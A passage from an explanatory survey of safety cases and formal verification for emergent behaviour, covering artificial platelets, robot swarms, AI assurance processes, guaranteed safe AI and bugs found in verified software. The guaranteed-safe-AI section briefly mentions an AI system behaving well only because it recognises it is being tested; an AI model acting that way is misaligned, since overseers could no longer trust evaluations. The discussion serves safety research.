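| No stable, long-term clot forms. | The platelets fail to release the substances that start the second stage of clotting. |

Two of the scenarios have no corresponding hazard. Alexander and colleagues point out this gap for widespread clotting and describe their lists as only a starting point. A safety case that dealt perfectly with all seven hazards would still leave out widespread clotting. This gap is serious because the condition is usually fatal and doctors know that platelets are involved but not what the root cause is.

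A trial can miss an allergic reaction because the immune system learns. A patient's first dose might have no visible ill effect and the second a severe one, so a trial that gave each patient a single dose would not detect the reaction.

The developers can limit the safety case for the platelets to certain patients, but they can exclude only the dangers they know about. For example, if they know that a stent, a tube that holds an artery open, might attract unwanted clots, they can exclude patients with stents from the case and tell doctors about the restriction.

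### Hazards of one platelet and hazards of the group

A single platelet could in principle detect that it was in the wrong kind of tissue and destroy itself. It might not even need a sensor, because designers could make it stable only in the chemical conditions of a suitable blood vessel, so that it would break up and become inert anywhere else. Alexander and colleagues consider arguments about such hazards straightforward in principle, since they resemble the arguments engineers already make about ordinary machines.

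An oversized clot is harder to deal with because it involves many platelets, and no single platelet can detect it. The platelets would have to detect collectively that they had formed an unneeded clot, and then take it apart. This would add a second emergent behaviour to the clotting that makes them useful. Doctors could look for unwanted clots with a scanner instead, but a scanner might not be available, scanning might interfere with urgent treatment, and small clots are easy to miss.

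Numerical risk targets are also harder to apply to groups. As an illustration, Alexander and colleagues define a tolerable risk as fewer than 10⁻⁶ expected accidents per use, a figure they call arbitrary. It applies to all the platelets in one patient, perhaps billions of them, and they warn that there is no simple way to derive failure rates for individual platelets from accident rates for the group.

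Some invented figures show why. Suppose a patient receives a billion platelets.

| How an accident happens | Highest tolerable probability that a given platelet fails |
|---|---|
| One faulty platelet is enough, and platelets fail independently. | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| It takes a million faulty platelets, and platelets fail independently. | Just under 10⁻³ |
| One cause, such as an immune reaction, makes them all fail together. | 10⁻⁶ |

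The group limit is the same in each row, but the limit for one platelet varies by a factor of about a trillion. To choose a row, engineers have to know how faulty platelets interact with each other and with healthy ones, which is the part of the system they understand least. Formal refinement has the same problem as argument, since a proof would also need premises about those interactions.

### What the platelet argument covers

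Alexander and colleagues argue over the identified hazards and develop two branches in some detail. One concerns unexpected interactions with membranes. For the kidney's membrane, it has four pieces of evidence:

- Theory predicts that artificial platelets affect the membrane just as natural ones do.
- A detailed simulation shows no interaction with the membrane.
- Examination of test animals finds no damage to the membrane.
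- Patients in clinical trials report no symptoms of damage.

These lines of evidence are less independent than they look. The hazard is that the artificial platelets behave differently from natural ones, and the theory predicts that they don't. If the programmers built that theory into the simulation, its results would almost certainly agree with the theory, and only the evidence from animals and patients would provide a separate check. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have no accepted way to combine the strength of several lines of evidence, and they cite research in which the usual intuition, that an extra line strengthens the argument, is sometimes misleading.

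The claim in the other branch is that the platelets last long enough. Experiments would establish their lifespan under good conditions. For bad conditions, this branch covers attack by the immune system and reactions with drugs, and it ends in undeveloped goals.

Neither branch depends on an emergent property. Alexander and colleagues did this deliberately, so that engineers can handle as many hazards as possible by simple means and save their effort for the difficult ones. This is sensible, but it leaves the oversized clot, their clearest example of an emergent hazard, without an argument. They write that such hazards will need new techniques. The study shows how to organise a safety case around an emergent hazard, but not how to argue that the hazard is under control.

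### Searching for hazards by simulation

Brainstorming is less effective when an accident depends on how many agents react to one another. Suppose the crew of a military reconnaissance aircraft mistake a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on which other units are nearby, what their orders are and whether their crews expect a ceasefire. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, applied an automated search to a military system of systems, and the platelet paper describes the full method:

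1. **Choose what to look for.** The engineers take an existing description of the system and list the accidents that concern them, such as collisions. They also choose the missions to simulate and the deviations to try. A deviation is a departure from normal behaviour, such as the loss of a radio. To find deviations, the engineers apply five guide words to each of six parts of a generic agent.
2. **Build the simulation.** They model each aircraft, vehicle or command post as an agent with its own behaviour, and check that the agents can exchange the messages they need.
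3. **Choose which combinations to run.** Thirty possible deviations give more than a billion combinations, so the engineers assign each deviation a probability and run only the combinations that are likely enough. They took their threshold from the nuclear industry, which does not study failures rarer than about 10⁻⁷ per year.
4. **Look for patterns.** A learning program compares the deviations in each run with the accidents that followed. It produces rules such as "if aircraft 1 loses its radio, it collides with aircraft 2".
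5. **Trace the causes.** Another program works backwards through the record of a single run. It might find that a drone bombed a target because it had adopted the goal of destroying an enemy unit, and that it had adopted this goal because of a sensor report.
6. **Judge the results.** The engineers decide whether the accident could really happen. If it could, they change the design, the way the agents work together or the safety policy.

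Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 assumes that deviations are independent. This assumption can be as misleading here as it was for the ambulance service's phone and fax. At Überlingen, the control centre was short of staff while technicians were working on the radar system. If such work usually takes place at night, when fewer controllers are on duty, the two conditions coincide much more often than the product of their probabilities, and the engineers might never run that combination.

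The search also varies deviations more thoroughly than starting positions. Alexander and colleagues recognise that an accident may happen without any failure if the system is in the wrong state. For example, the three aircraft are on converging courses even though every crew follows the rules. The method would reveal that conflict only if the engineers had happened to choose a mission in which three aircraft converged like this.

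Alexander and colleagues claim only that the method can find hazards. They consider it worthwhile if it finds one real hazard that other methods missed, even if it also produces several false ones. By 2008 it had done well in two case studies, one hypothetical and one supplied by industry, but they wanted to see that success repeated in a real development project.

They are more cautious about using simulation as evidence that a system is safe. The search may miss hazards in the model, and the model may omit real hazards. Engineers who see no accidents in a detailed animation may come to believe that none will happen. A plausible explanation from the tracing program may also stop them looking for other causes. Lesage and Alexander, who used simulation to study robots that work beside people, add that a safety case relying on simulated tests must also justify the simulated environment.

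### Swarms of robots and drones

Robot swarms also behave in emergent ways, and they are closer to practical use than artificial platelets. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing safety standards for robots cover the individual robot and not the swarm. They propose a process with six stages:

1. Identify the hazards of the whole swarm and set its safety requirements.
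2. Turn these into measurable limits.
3. Decide what data and test environments the developers need.
4. Design rules for individual robots that produce the desired swarm behaviour.
5. Verify the result against the limits.
6. Install the swarm and test it in realistic conditions.

Each stage has its own GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case. The example is a robot swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that stationary robots block an important route.

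| Type of requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance | In a day without faults, the swarm has fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 m/s. |
| Adaptability | At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site. |
| Human safety | A robot within 3 m of a guest moves at less than 0.25 m/s. |
| Environment | The swarm works as required on slopes of up to 20 degrees. |

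The adaptability requirement describes the whole swarm but is defined precisely in terms of single robots. A robot is stationary if it has not moved for more than ten seconds, and an observer can check the requirement by counting stationary robots. Another requirement, that every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds, fits the KAOS pattern for Achieve goals: Outside ⇒ ◇≤100s Moves. At least for these properties, the language needed to describe the swarm is close to the language used for single robots.

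Putting all the requirements into logic might have exposed a problem with one of them, which requires that high-speed collisions increase by less than 0.1% if communications fail in 10% of the robots. A swarm that meets the performance requirement in the table has no such collisions on a day without faults, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The 0.1% limit makes sense only for an average over many days, and *AERoS* does not specify one.

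Abeywickrama and colleagues match the verification method to the requirement. They suggest simulations or real robots for the effects of a faulty wheel, whose physics is hard to model formally, and a probabilistic model for the time robots spend stationary. *AERoS* does not include a complete worked example, but an expert reviewed the requirements and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulation of a 4 m by 4 m laboratory. An event with thousands of guests would need a much larger space and probably many more robots. Because emergent behaviour can change with the number of agents, a real safety case would need a separate argument that the results still hold at that scale. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), takes its requirements from this process and checks a swarm against them using several methods.

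In many safety-critical systems, engineers don't have to prove that a complicated controller always behaves well, because a simpler monitor can veto its dangerous commands. In 2008, Alexander and colleagues could not see how to limit an emergent property in this way. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) attempts something similar for search-and-rescue drones. Each drone tracks its own health, and the design is meant to stop the swarm's unpredictable replanning from breaking safety limits. The paper then uses a mathematical model of failures to calculate what proportion of faults a safety monitor must catch to keep the probability of a hazardous failure below 10⁻⁷. The framework is a theoretical argument, and nobody has yet tested it on a real swarm.

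### Machine learning and autonomous systems

*AERoS* adapts a process called AMLAS, which researchers at York wrote for machine-learning components. These components raise a related problem because they learn a task from examples, and nobody writes down exactly what they should do. A developer who shows a program thousands of pictures of pedestrians still has no formula for "pedestrian" from which to derive subgoals.

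AMLAS has the six stages that *AERoS* borrowed, but it puts more emphasis on data. Developers have to argue that the training examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they test the finished program on difficult examples that were not used to build it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) sets out a companion process that covers the whole autonomous system in eight phases.

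Users of SACE identify hazards one scenario at a time, because the system's surroundings are too complex for a single list, and they must argue that they have considered enough scenarios. They must also plan for the system leaving the conditions it was designed for, when handing control to a person may be impossible. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly requires safety cases for robots in nuclear plants to explain how the robots handle failures without human help.

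*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have used AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency brake that protects pedestrians, and software that helps doctors make decisions. People outside the York group wrote the safety case for the brake, so others can apply AMLAS. But the paper also admits that AMLAS is imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs. Two teams could therefore follow every phase and stop at very different levels of confidence.

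Since then, safety cases have spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, notes that leading developers now include safety cases in their safety policies and that two international research reports recommend work on them. It also finds significant limitations in the safety cases AI researchers have proposed, even those that draw on established practice, and offers lessons from safety engineering. The difficulties with the platelets apply here too. A developer needs to define acceptable safety, state the setting and give some reason to think the list of hazards is complete, but a general-purpose model has no single setting.

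### Systems that nobody designed as a whole

Some systems never had a developer who could write a safety case. Supply chains, hospitals and transport networks may come to depend on one another without an overall plan, as many people discovered during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems*, McDermid, Garnett and colleagues (2021) write that engineers cannot predict a complex system's behaviour just from knowing its parts and their interactions. The claim is more convincing for unplanned systems, because nobody has a full list of the interactions. It is too strong as a general statement, since the rules of Conway's Game of Life are enough to predict how a glider moves.

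A longer account of the same framework, *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), divides the management of such systems into governance, management and technical layers. For each system, analysts look for the causes of complexity, their consequences and the failures that could follow, and then for controls, some in the design and others in daily operation.

The Überlingen accident, one of those behind the framework, involved problems in every layer: unclear international rules, tolerated understaffing and a missing conflict warning. A clear rule that crews must follow TCAS would have been a design control, and a second air traffic controller would have been an operational one. The framework helps investigators and regulators look beyond the equipment, but it does not provide a way to decide whether a system is safe enough.

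### When engineers cannot argue that the list is complete

Critics of this approach suspect that a safety argument may only hide engineers' ignorance of how a system behaves. Engineers can still draw a neat tree, cite a simulation and call the rest a matter of judgement. The platelet case could easily be misused in this way, because GSN would not prevent engineers from deleting the undeveloped goals.

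Alexander and colleagues argue that evidence of a careful search is not enough to support the claim that a list of hazards is adequately complete. They add that if a system is extremely complicated and uses poorly understood technology, its developers may be unable to support this claim, and it may then not be possible to certify the system. The developers then have to change the design, or the whole concept, until they can analyse it.

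This answer makes ignorance a reason to refuse approval. It also fits the evidence better than the more hopeful view that argument can succeed wherever proof fails, since argument and proof both need somebody to understand the system. But it depends heavily on the people who apply it, because a gap in a hazard list is not caught automatically, as a gap in a proof is by a proof checker. Alexander and colleagues admit that confidence in the list's completeness must ultimately come from a theory of when such confidence is reasonable, but they do not offer one.

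In their own example, a regulator who followed this reasoning would clearly have to refuse to certify artificial platelets until somebody can explain how they might cause clots to form in many vessels at once, or design platelets that cannot. Nobody knows what causes this kind of clotting, and no hazard on the list leads to it.

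## Formal methods for emergent behaviour

Before a regulator could certify artificial platelets, somebody would have to explain how interactions between the platelets could cause harm. Several research groups have tried to explain such harm formally for cars, robot swarms, emergency services and AI. They have to answer three claims: that nobody wrote down the dangerous property, that nobody can express it in the language used to describe the parts, and that the parts change independently.

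### Splitting a safety goal part of the way

In *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (2008), Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University accept that safety is emergent and ask how much of a safety goal engineers can still assign to individual components. They add two steps to formal goal refinement. Engineers first trace the paths by which components affect the goal, including indirect paths through other components. In the two-aircraft example, the radar does not move either aircraft, but its readings affect the alert, which in turn affects the controller, the crew, the course and finally the distance between the aircraft.

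The engineers then choose a coverage strategy, which guides how they assign subgoals along these paths. For example, they might make one component wholly responsible for the goal, or give two components overlapping duties so that either can protect it. Black and Koopman tried the method on a lift with distributed controls and on a semi-autonomous car.

A goal composes fully from its subgoals when they meet KAOS's completeness condition, which means that they entail the goal. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, define composable and emergent behaviour mathematically and identify special cases in which engineers can decompose an emergent goal in part. A simple way to picture a partial decomposition is:

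G ⇔ G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn ∧ X

Here the components can guarantee G1 to Gn, and X stands for whatever else the goal needs that nobody has been able to assign to a component. The goal fails if any component violates its subgoal, and it may fail even if they all meet their subgoals, because X may not hold.

X might contain, for example, a conflict between two control systems in a car. *Safety Critical Design Process (& ISO 26262)* (Mezic, Boesch and colleagues, 2011) describes a car that speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. In the car behind, the adaptive cruise control speeds up to follow, while the collision avoidance system tries to slow down. Each system is safe by itself, but their opposite commands create a danger.

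Black and Koopman derived subgoals for the main subsystems of their semi-autonomous car and ran monitors on an implementation of it, some checking the safety goals of the whole car and others checking the subgoals. Each moment of driving falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each kind of monitor detects a violation.

| | The car meets its safety goal | The car violates its safety goal |
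|---|---|---|
| Every subsystem meets its subgoal | Normal driving | The subsystem monitors miss the violation. |
| Some subsystem violates its subgoal | The subgoal is stricter than necessary, or another subsystem made up for the failure. | The subsystem monitors catch the violation. |

The subsystem monitors caught some violations and missed others. If the monitors worked correctly and the domain properties held, a single missed violation shows that the subgoals do not entail the goal. The subgoals were still useful, and the monitors also revealed safety-related errors that a human tester might not notice. The experiment supports using partial decomposition to detect problems, but it does not give engineers a way to find X.

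### When each component relies on the other

To derive a property of a whole system from its components, engineers often use assume-guarantee reasoning. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, outlines the usual form:

1. Verify that component A guarantees p if its environment guarantees q.
2. Verify that component B guarantees q if its environment guarantees p.
3. Put A and B together. Each is now the other's environment, so together they guarantee both p and q.

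The York group's safety policy for two converging aircraft has this shape, since each crew relies on the other to follow its rule.

The third step looks circular, and with careless definitions it is invalid. Suppose that components A and B each always display the same number as the other. If B always displays 1, so does A, and vice versa. Both conditional promises hold, yet both components could display 0 forever.

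A sound version puts a time step between the assumption and the guarantee. A must make p true in the first state, and in each later state as long as q has been true in all earlier states. B must do the same for q, assuming p. Neither can be the first to break its guarantee, so by induction both guarantees hold in every state. The two displays do not meet these conditions because neither guarantees a 1 in the first state.

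This argument requires a first moment when somebody breaks a promise, so it works for safety properties in the logician's sense but not for promises that use "eventually". If two crews each promise to turn at some point after the other has turned, both can keep their promises by flying straight on forever. Deadlines solve this problem. If each crew must turn by a fixed time unless the other has already missed its deadline, neither can justify waiting, and both turn.

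Rushby himself worries that people usually design components without knowing what they will be combined with, so the components' assumptions and guarantees match only through luck or foresight. At Überlingen, for example, TCAS relied on both crews following its advice, but no clear rule guaranteed that they would.

Rushby describes two ways to reduce the need for foresight. Engineers can verify A in an idealised environment and later show that the real B refines that environment. Or they can design A first, work out the weakest assumptions under which it does its job, and change the design if those assumptions are implausible.

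### Letting a model checker find the assumptions

Rushby demonstrates the second approach on a self-checking pair, a common design for tolerating random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same sensor data to two identical controllers, and a checker compares their outputs and signals a fault if they differ. The goal is □(¬fault → output = ideal), which means that whenever the checker signals no fault, the output is the one a perfect controller would produce.

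He gave this design to a model checker with no assumptions about which faults could occur together. Each time the tool found a trace that violated the goal, he added an assumption that excluded it. Four assumptions were enough to prove the goal.

| What can go wrong | How much it matters |
|---|---|
| Both controllers fail and produce the same wrong output. | Very little, since it takes two failures that happen to match |
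| The distributor sends one controller wrong data, and the other controller fails in a way that makes the outputs match. | Very little, for the same reason |
| The distributor sends the controllers different data, and two healthy controllers happen to produce the same output. | Plausible, but the designers can prevent it by sending the data to the checker too |
| The distributor sends both controllers the same wrong data. | The most important case, because comparing the controllers cannot reveal it |

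The third case is easy to overlook. A distributor may be just a soldered joint, but if the joint weakens the voltage, one controller may read a 1 and the other a 0. The model checker found this case because Rushby had left the controllers' formula unspecified. If he had used a simple formula such as x + 1, different data would always have produced different outputs, and the model checker would not have found the case.

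This search is a good answer to the unanticipated interactions that Rushby warned about, because he only had to let the distributor send any value and did not have to think of the faulty joint in advance. However, the search covered only the connections in his diagram, and he assumed that the checker never fails. For unanticipated connections, he recommends partitioning, which isolates subsystems that share a computer or network so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Even so, he judged in 2011 that engineers could not yet guarantee critical properties of a whole system by reasoning about its components separately. He points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies complete aircraft and engines, not components.

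### Robot swarms of any size

The self-checking pair has only four parts, whereas a robot swarm may have hundreds. In 2005, Alan Winfield, Clare Dixon, Michael Fisher and colleagues began specifying swarms in temporal logic. They later model-checked a control algorithm that makes a robot with a short-range radio turn back when it loses contact with its neighbours. A natural requirement for such a swarm is □◇Connected, which means a robot may lose contact but always regains it.

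To make the search possible, they replaced continuous space with a small grid and modelled only a few robots. Even on an eight-by-eight grid, a robot that can face in four directions has 256 possible states, so three robots have almost 17 million combined states and ten have more than 10²⁴.

If the robots in a swarm are identical, engineers can count how many are doing each activity and ignore which robot is which. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this idea to study a foraging swarm with a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a property is to hold. A hundred robots with five possible activities have about 10⁷⁰ combined states, but only about 4.6 million different sets of counts. However, the model no longer records where any robot is. It takes the chance of finding food or meeting another robot as an input, so it cannot show that stationary robots are blocking a particular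 doorway.

Neither approach covers a swarm whose size is unknown in advance. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed parameterised methods for proving a property for every number of robots at once. One way is to find a cutoff, a swarm size such that if the property holds for all swarms up to that size, it holds for all larger ones.

A doorway example shows how a cutoff can work. Suppose robots act one at a time, and a robot may enter the doorway only when it is empty. The property to check is that two robots are never in the doorway together. If a swarm of a thousand robots could violate this property, two particular robots would be in the doorway at the same moment. Deleting the other 998 from the trace leaves a trace that the rule still permits, because removing robots cannot make an empty doorway occupied. Two robots could therefore violate the property by themselves, so it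 is enough to check a swarm of two.

The same argument fails for the right-of-way rule, which helps explain why proofs about pairs of aircraft did not carry over to three. Suppose A and B collide because A was holding its course for C. If we delete C, the rule no longer justifies A holding its course, so the remaining trace breaks the rule. Any cutoff for collisions under that rule would have to be at least three aircraft.

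No procedure can settle such questions for every possible kind of swarm, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio restrict how the robots interact. Their methods suit simple, identical robots with a limited number of states. Within those limits, a cutoff could give engineers a reason, missing from *AERoS*, to believe that results from a small laboratory swarm also hold for a large one. They would still have to show that real robots, with worn wheels and unreliable radios, behave like the ones in the model.

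### Contracts between systems with different owners

Unlike the robots in a swarm, the members of a system of systems usually have different owners. COMPASS, a research project funded by the European Union, modelled such systems using contracts, which limit what each member may do without specifying its behaviour completely. Engineers may know too little about how a member works inside to specify more.

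*A Formal Model-Based Approach to Engineering Systems-of-Systems* (Fitzgerald, Bryans and Payne, 2012) models how London's emergency services handle casualty figures after a major incident. Journalists who collect figures from several sources may count the same people twice. Officers at the scene, known as Bronze command, therefore pass their figures to Silver command, which passes them to Gold command, the only level that may clear them for release.

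The specification of the whole describes each piece of information by three events: somebody learns it, somebody clears it, and somebody releases it. A more detailed model adds the levels of command and the messages between them. In this case, engineers can connect the language of the parts with the language of the whole just by hiding the internal messages. A model checker can then test whether the detailed model permits only what the specification permits.

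Engineers have to be careful about which events they hide. Fitzgerald and colleagues then divide Gold between the police, fire and ambulance services, each of which clears the figures separately. To compare this version with the specification, they also hide the clearing events, so the check would pass even if Gold released figures that nobody had cleared. A second model, which describes data instead of events, rules this out by requiring every released item to belong to the set of cleared items. But the notations did not yet have a fully consistent mathematical basis, which limited how much of the analysis the tools could automate.

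COMPASS later produced a single language for such models. In *Model-based Engineering of Emergence in a Collaborative SoS*, Ingram, Payne and colleagues use it to study traffic near an international border. After an accident, signs along the road should slow approaching drivers gradually, so that nobody meets stationary traffic at full speed. If the accident is close to the border, the signs in both countries have to form one sequence, although neither country controls them all. A contract requires each country to manage its own signs and respond to its neighbour's requests to slow traffic. Either country can replace its traffic system without invalidating the analysis, provided the new system keeps to the contract.

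The contract, as Ingram and colleagues present it, has a gap. The country with the accident guarantees only that the speed it requests from its neighbour is higher than the speed it wants near the accident. The neighbour assumes that the requested speed is no higher than its own national limit. A request for 100 km/h to a neighbour with a limit of 90 km/h can therefore satisfy the guarantee but violate the assumption. The project's tools generate proof obligations, which can expose this kind of mismatch while it is still easy to correct.

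A contract does not force members to comply, and Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to ensure that independent members respect the common goals. The proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if they do, so somebody has to monitor their compliance.

Engineers can also apply goal refinement to a system of systems without building a detailed model of every member. Ponsard, Massonet and Deprez start with the overall goals, look for obstacles, and bring in further systems to deal with them. In their example of disaster recovery, the normal emergency service has too few trained staff to treat all the injured. The plan therefore adds goals to summon more medical staff and reschedule hospital work, and brings in the police to keep order on the roads and the armed forces to repair infrastructure. The engineers build a quantitative model only where a goal needs one, such as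 a road map with known traffic jams to predict ambulance travel times.

### Refinement with room for unspecified behaviour

All these methods start from a property that somebody has stated. Ailane, Knieke and Rausch (2022), in *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?*, try to include behaviour that nobody specified. Their starting point is a chain of sets of traces:

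Observed ⊆ Implementation ⊆ Design ⊆ Requirements

Ailane and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody specified and that appears when the system runs. Such behaviour occurs in practice. But if each step of development is a refinement, the requirements allow everything that people observe in the finished system, which implies that emergent behaviour cannot occur.

They blame the assumption that the models are complete. Their extended version divides both the requirements and the design into a specified part, to which refinement applies as before, and an unspecified part for behaviour engineers have not yet discovered. They plan to observe the running system, learn specifications from its behaviour and add them to the models.

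The contradiction is a smaller problem for refinement than it first appears. Engineers can prove the two links on the right because each connects one model with another, but they cannot prove the link on the left, which connects a model with the world. Ailane and colleagues themselves observe that hardware and surroundings can produce behaviour that a model of the code alone leaves out. In the two-aircraft example, aircraft closing at 300 m/s would break the left-hand link but would not reveal a mistake in the refinement.

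Their definition also misses emergent behaviour that satisfies the requirements but could still surprise everyone. A requirement such as "always at least 1,000 m apart" permits countless traces that nobody has imagined, including two flight paths that weave back and forth at a safe distance. The extended model lets engineers record a surprise once they have seen it, but it offers no guarantee about future surprises.

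### Guaranteed safe AI

The gap between languages is especially wide in a large AI model, because its parts are billions of numbers, none of which describes harm to a person. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), formal verification would need formal descriptions of the system, its environment and the property the system should have. KAOS's satisfaction argument needs much the same things.

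Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this into a general proposal for making AI safe. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

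The proposal allows world models and specifications of varying ambition. At the lower end, the world model might be a simulator that is learned from data and that nobody can inspect. Further up, human experts audit every part of the model, and higher still, the model is a simplification proved faithful to the laws of physics. Specifications range from people's intuitive judgements to a complete account of everything humans want. Dalrymple and colleagues do not count the weakest versions as guaranteed safe.

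They argue that testing cannot provide the same assurance. Testers may miss a serious failure, an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and an AI system might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

People are too complicated to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover them all. The two-aircraft proof treated closing speeds the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

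Under this formula, a guarantee can weaken quickly. With one step per second and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 96% for the 36 seconds of the aircraft manoeuvre, but only about 3% for an hour. No proof inside the model can provide ε, so engineers need evidence and an argument for the value they choose.

### What the critics say

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Treating the parameters as exact real numbers does not help, because computers round them, and a proof that ignored the rounding would not apply to the model people use. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also finds that formal verification has serious scaling problems.

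Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that the verifier can check what the AI system produces, such as a flight plan, instead of the system itself. A short plan may be easy to check even if nobody understands how the AI produced it. This works only if people can wait for the check and the output has a precise meaning in the world model.

Writing the specification can be just as hard. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not hit anything, but "this chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder to write as a formula, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that formal methods often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a specification to use a neural network to recognise concepts like harm, but then the guarantee depends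 on what that network has learned.

The talk's most important objection is that the proposal only moves the problem, because the AI's developers must persuade people that the world model is accurate instead of persuading them that the AI is safe. The talk's example is a related proposal to require machines that synthesise DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what all of human DNA does, so nobody could write the world model.

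Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

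The last reply is sound, but the second is weaker. A planner can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict and ignore everything else, but a verifier has to cover every output the system might produce. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. This is the same problem as compiling a complete hazard list, but on a much larger scale.

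### From guaranteed AI to verified software

David Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

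The plan has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would no longer fund a separate team to develop machine learning for the programme, because general AI models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million intended for that work to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continued. Nora Ammann took over as director and wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

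The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. By November 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that its main security properties hold under stated assumptions about attackers. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system.

This aim is narrower, but formal methods suit it better. A program has an exact meaning, so a model of it can be much more accurate than a model of a conversation or a human body. AI can also do much of the work of finding proofs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects this to make formal verification practical for many components where it previously was not, but accepts that verification cannot remove every risk.

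The difficulty then shifts to the specification and assumptions. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as these, and that getting them right for a real system remains hard. ARIA still hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy networks, and other researchers continue to work on the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formally verified world models as a research priority but describes sound simplifications of physical laws as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings, check their plans against it and correct it when the world behaves differently. Such agents would be especially useful in systems whose parts keep changing, but for now the proposal is mainly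 a research vision.

### Which claims the methods answer

| Method | Nobody wrote the property down | Nobody can express it in terms of the parts | The parts change independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Koopman's path analysis and monitors | No, but monitors can reveal missing subgoals | In part | No |
| Assume-guarantee reasoning | No, but a search can reveal missing assumptions | No | Yes, while each part keeps its promise |
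| Swarm verification | No | Yes, for properties such as contact, position or numbers | Only for changes in the number of robots |
| COMPASS contracts | No | Yes, when engineers can define the whole by the parts' events and data | Yes, while each owner keeps to the contract |
| Extended refinement | Only after somebody observes the behaviour | No | No |
| Guaranteed safe AI | No | In part, with learned concepts | Only for changes that the world model allows |

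Formal methods work best against the claim about language, where researchers have repeatedly found definitions that connect the parts with the whole. They can also handle independent owners, provided somebody checks whether the owners keep their promises. They are weakest against the claim that nobody wrote the property down. Rushby can use a model checker to find an assumption he forgot, but only because he had already specified what the output should be.

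## What formal proofs have missed and what they cost

Rushby's self-checking pair was a small example. Other teams have proved whole programs correct, including an operating system kernel, a compiler and the control software of a driverless metro. Researchers who later searched some of these programs for faults found almost none in the parts the proofs covered, but they did find some in the specifications, assumptions, tools and nearby unproved code.

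### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and it has to keep working when messages go missing or a computer crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. For more than eight months they read the code, ran it under simulated network and disk failures, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

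| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proved protocols, which keep the computers' data consistent | 0 | None |
| The "shim layer", mostly unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. |
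| The verification tools | 3 | A script reported success after the proving program had crashed. |

The shim-layer faults broke assumptions that the proved code relied on. Chapar's algorithms, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a message format that can lose or repeat messages. One of the 11 faults is a borderline case: Verdi crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from proved code ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

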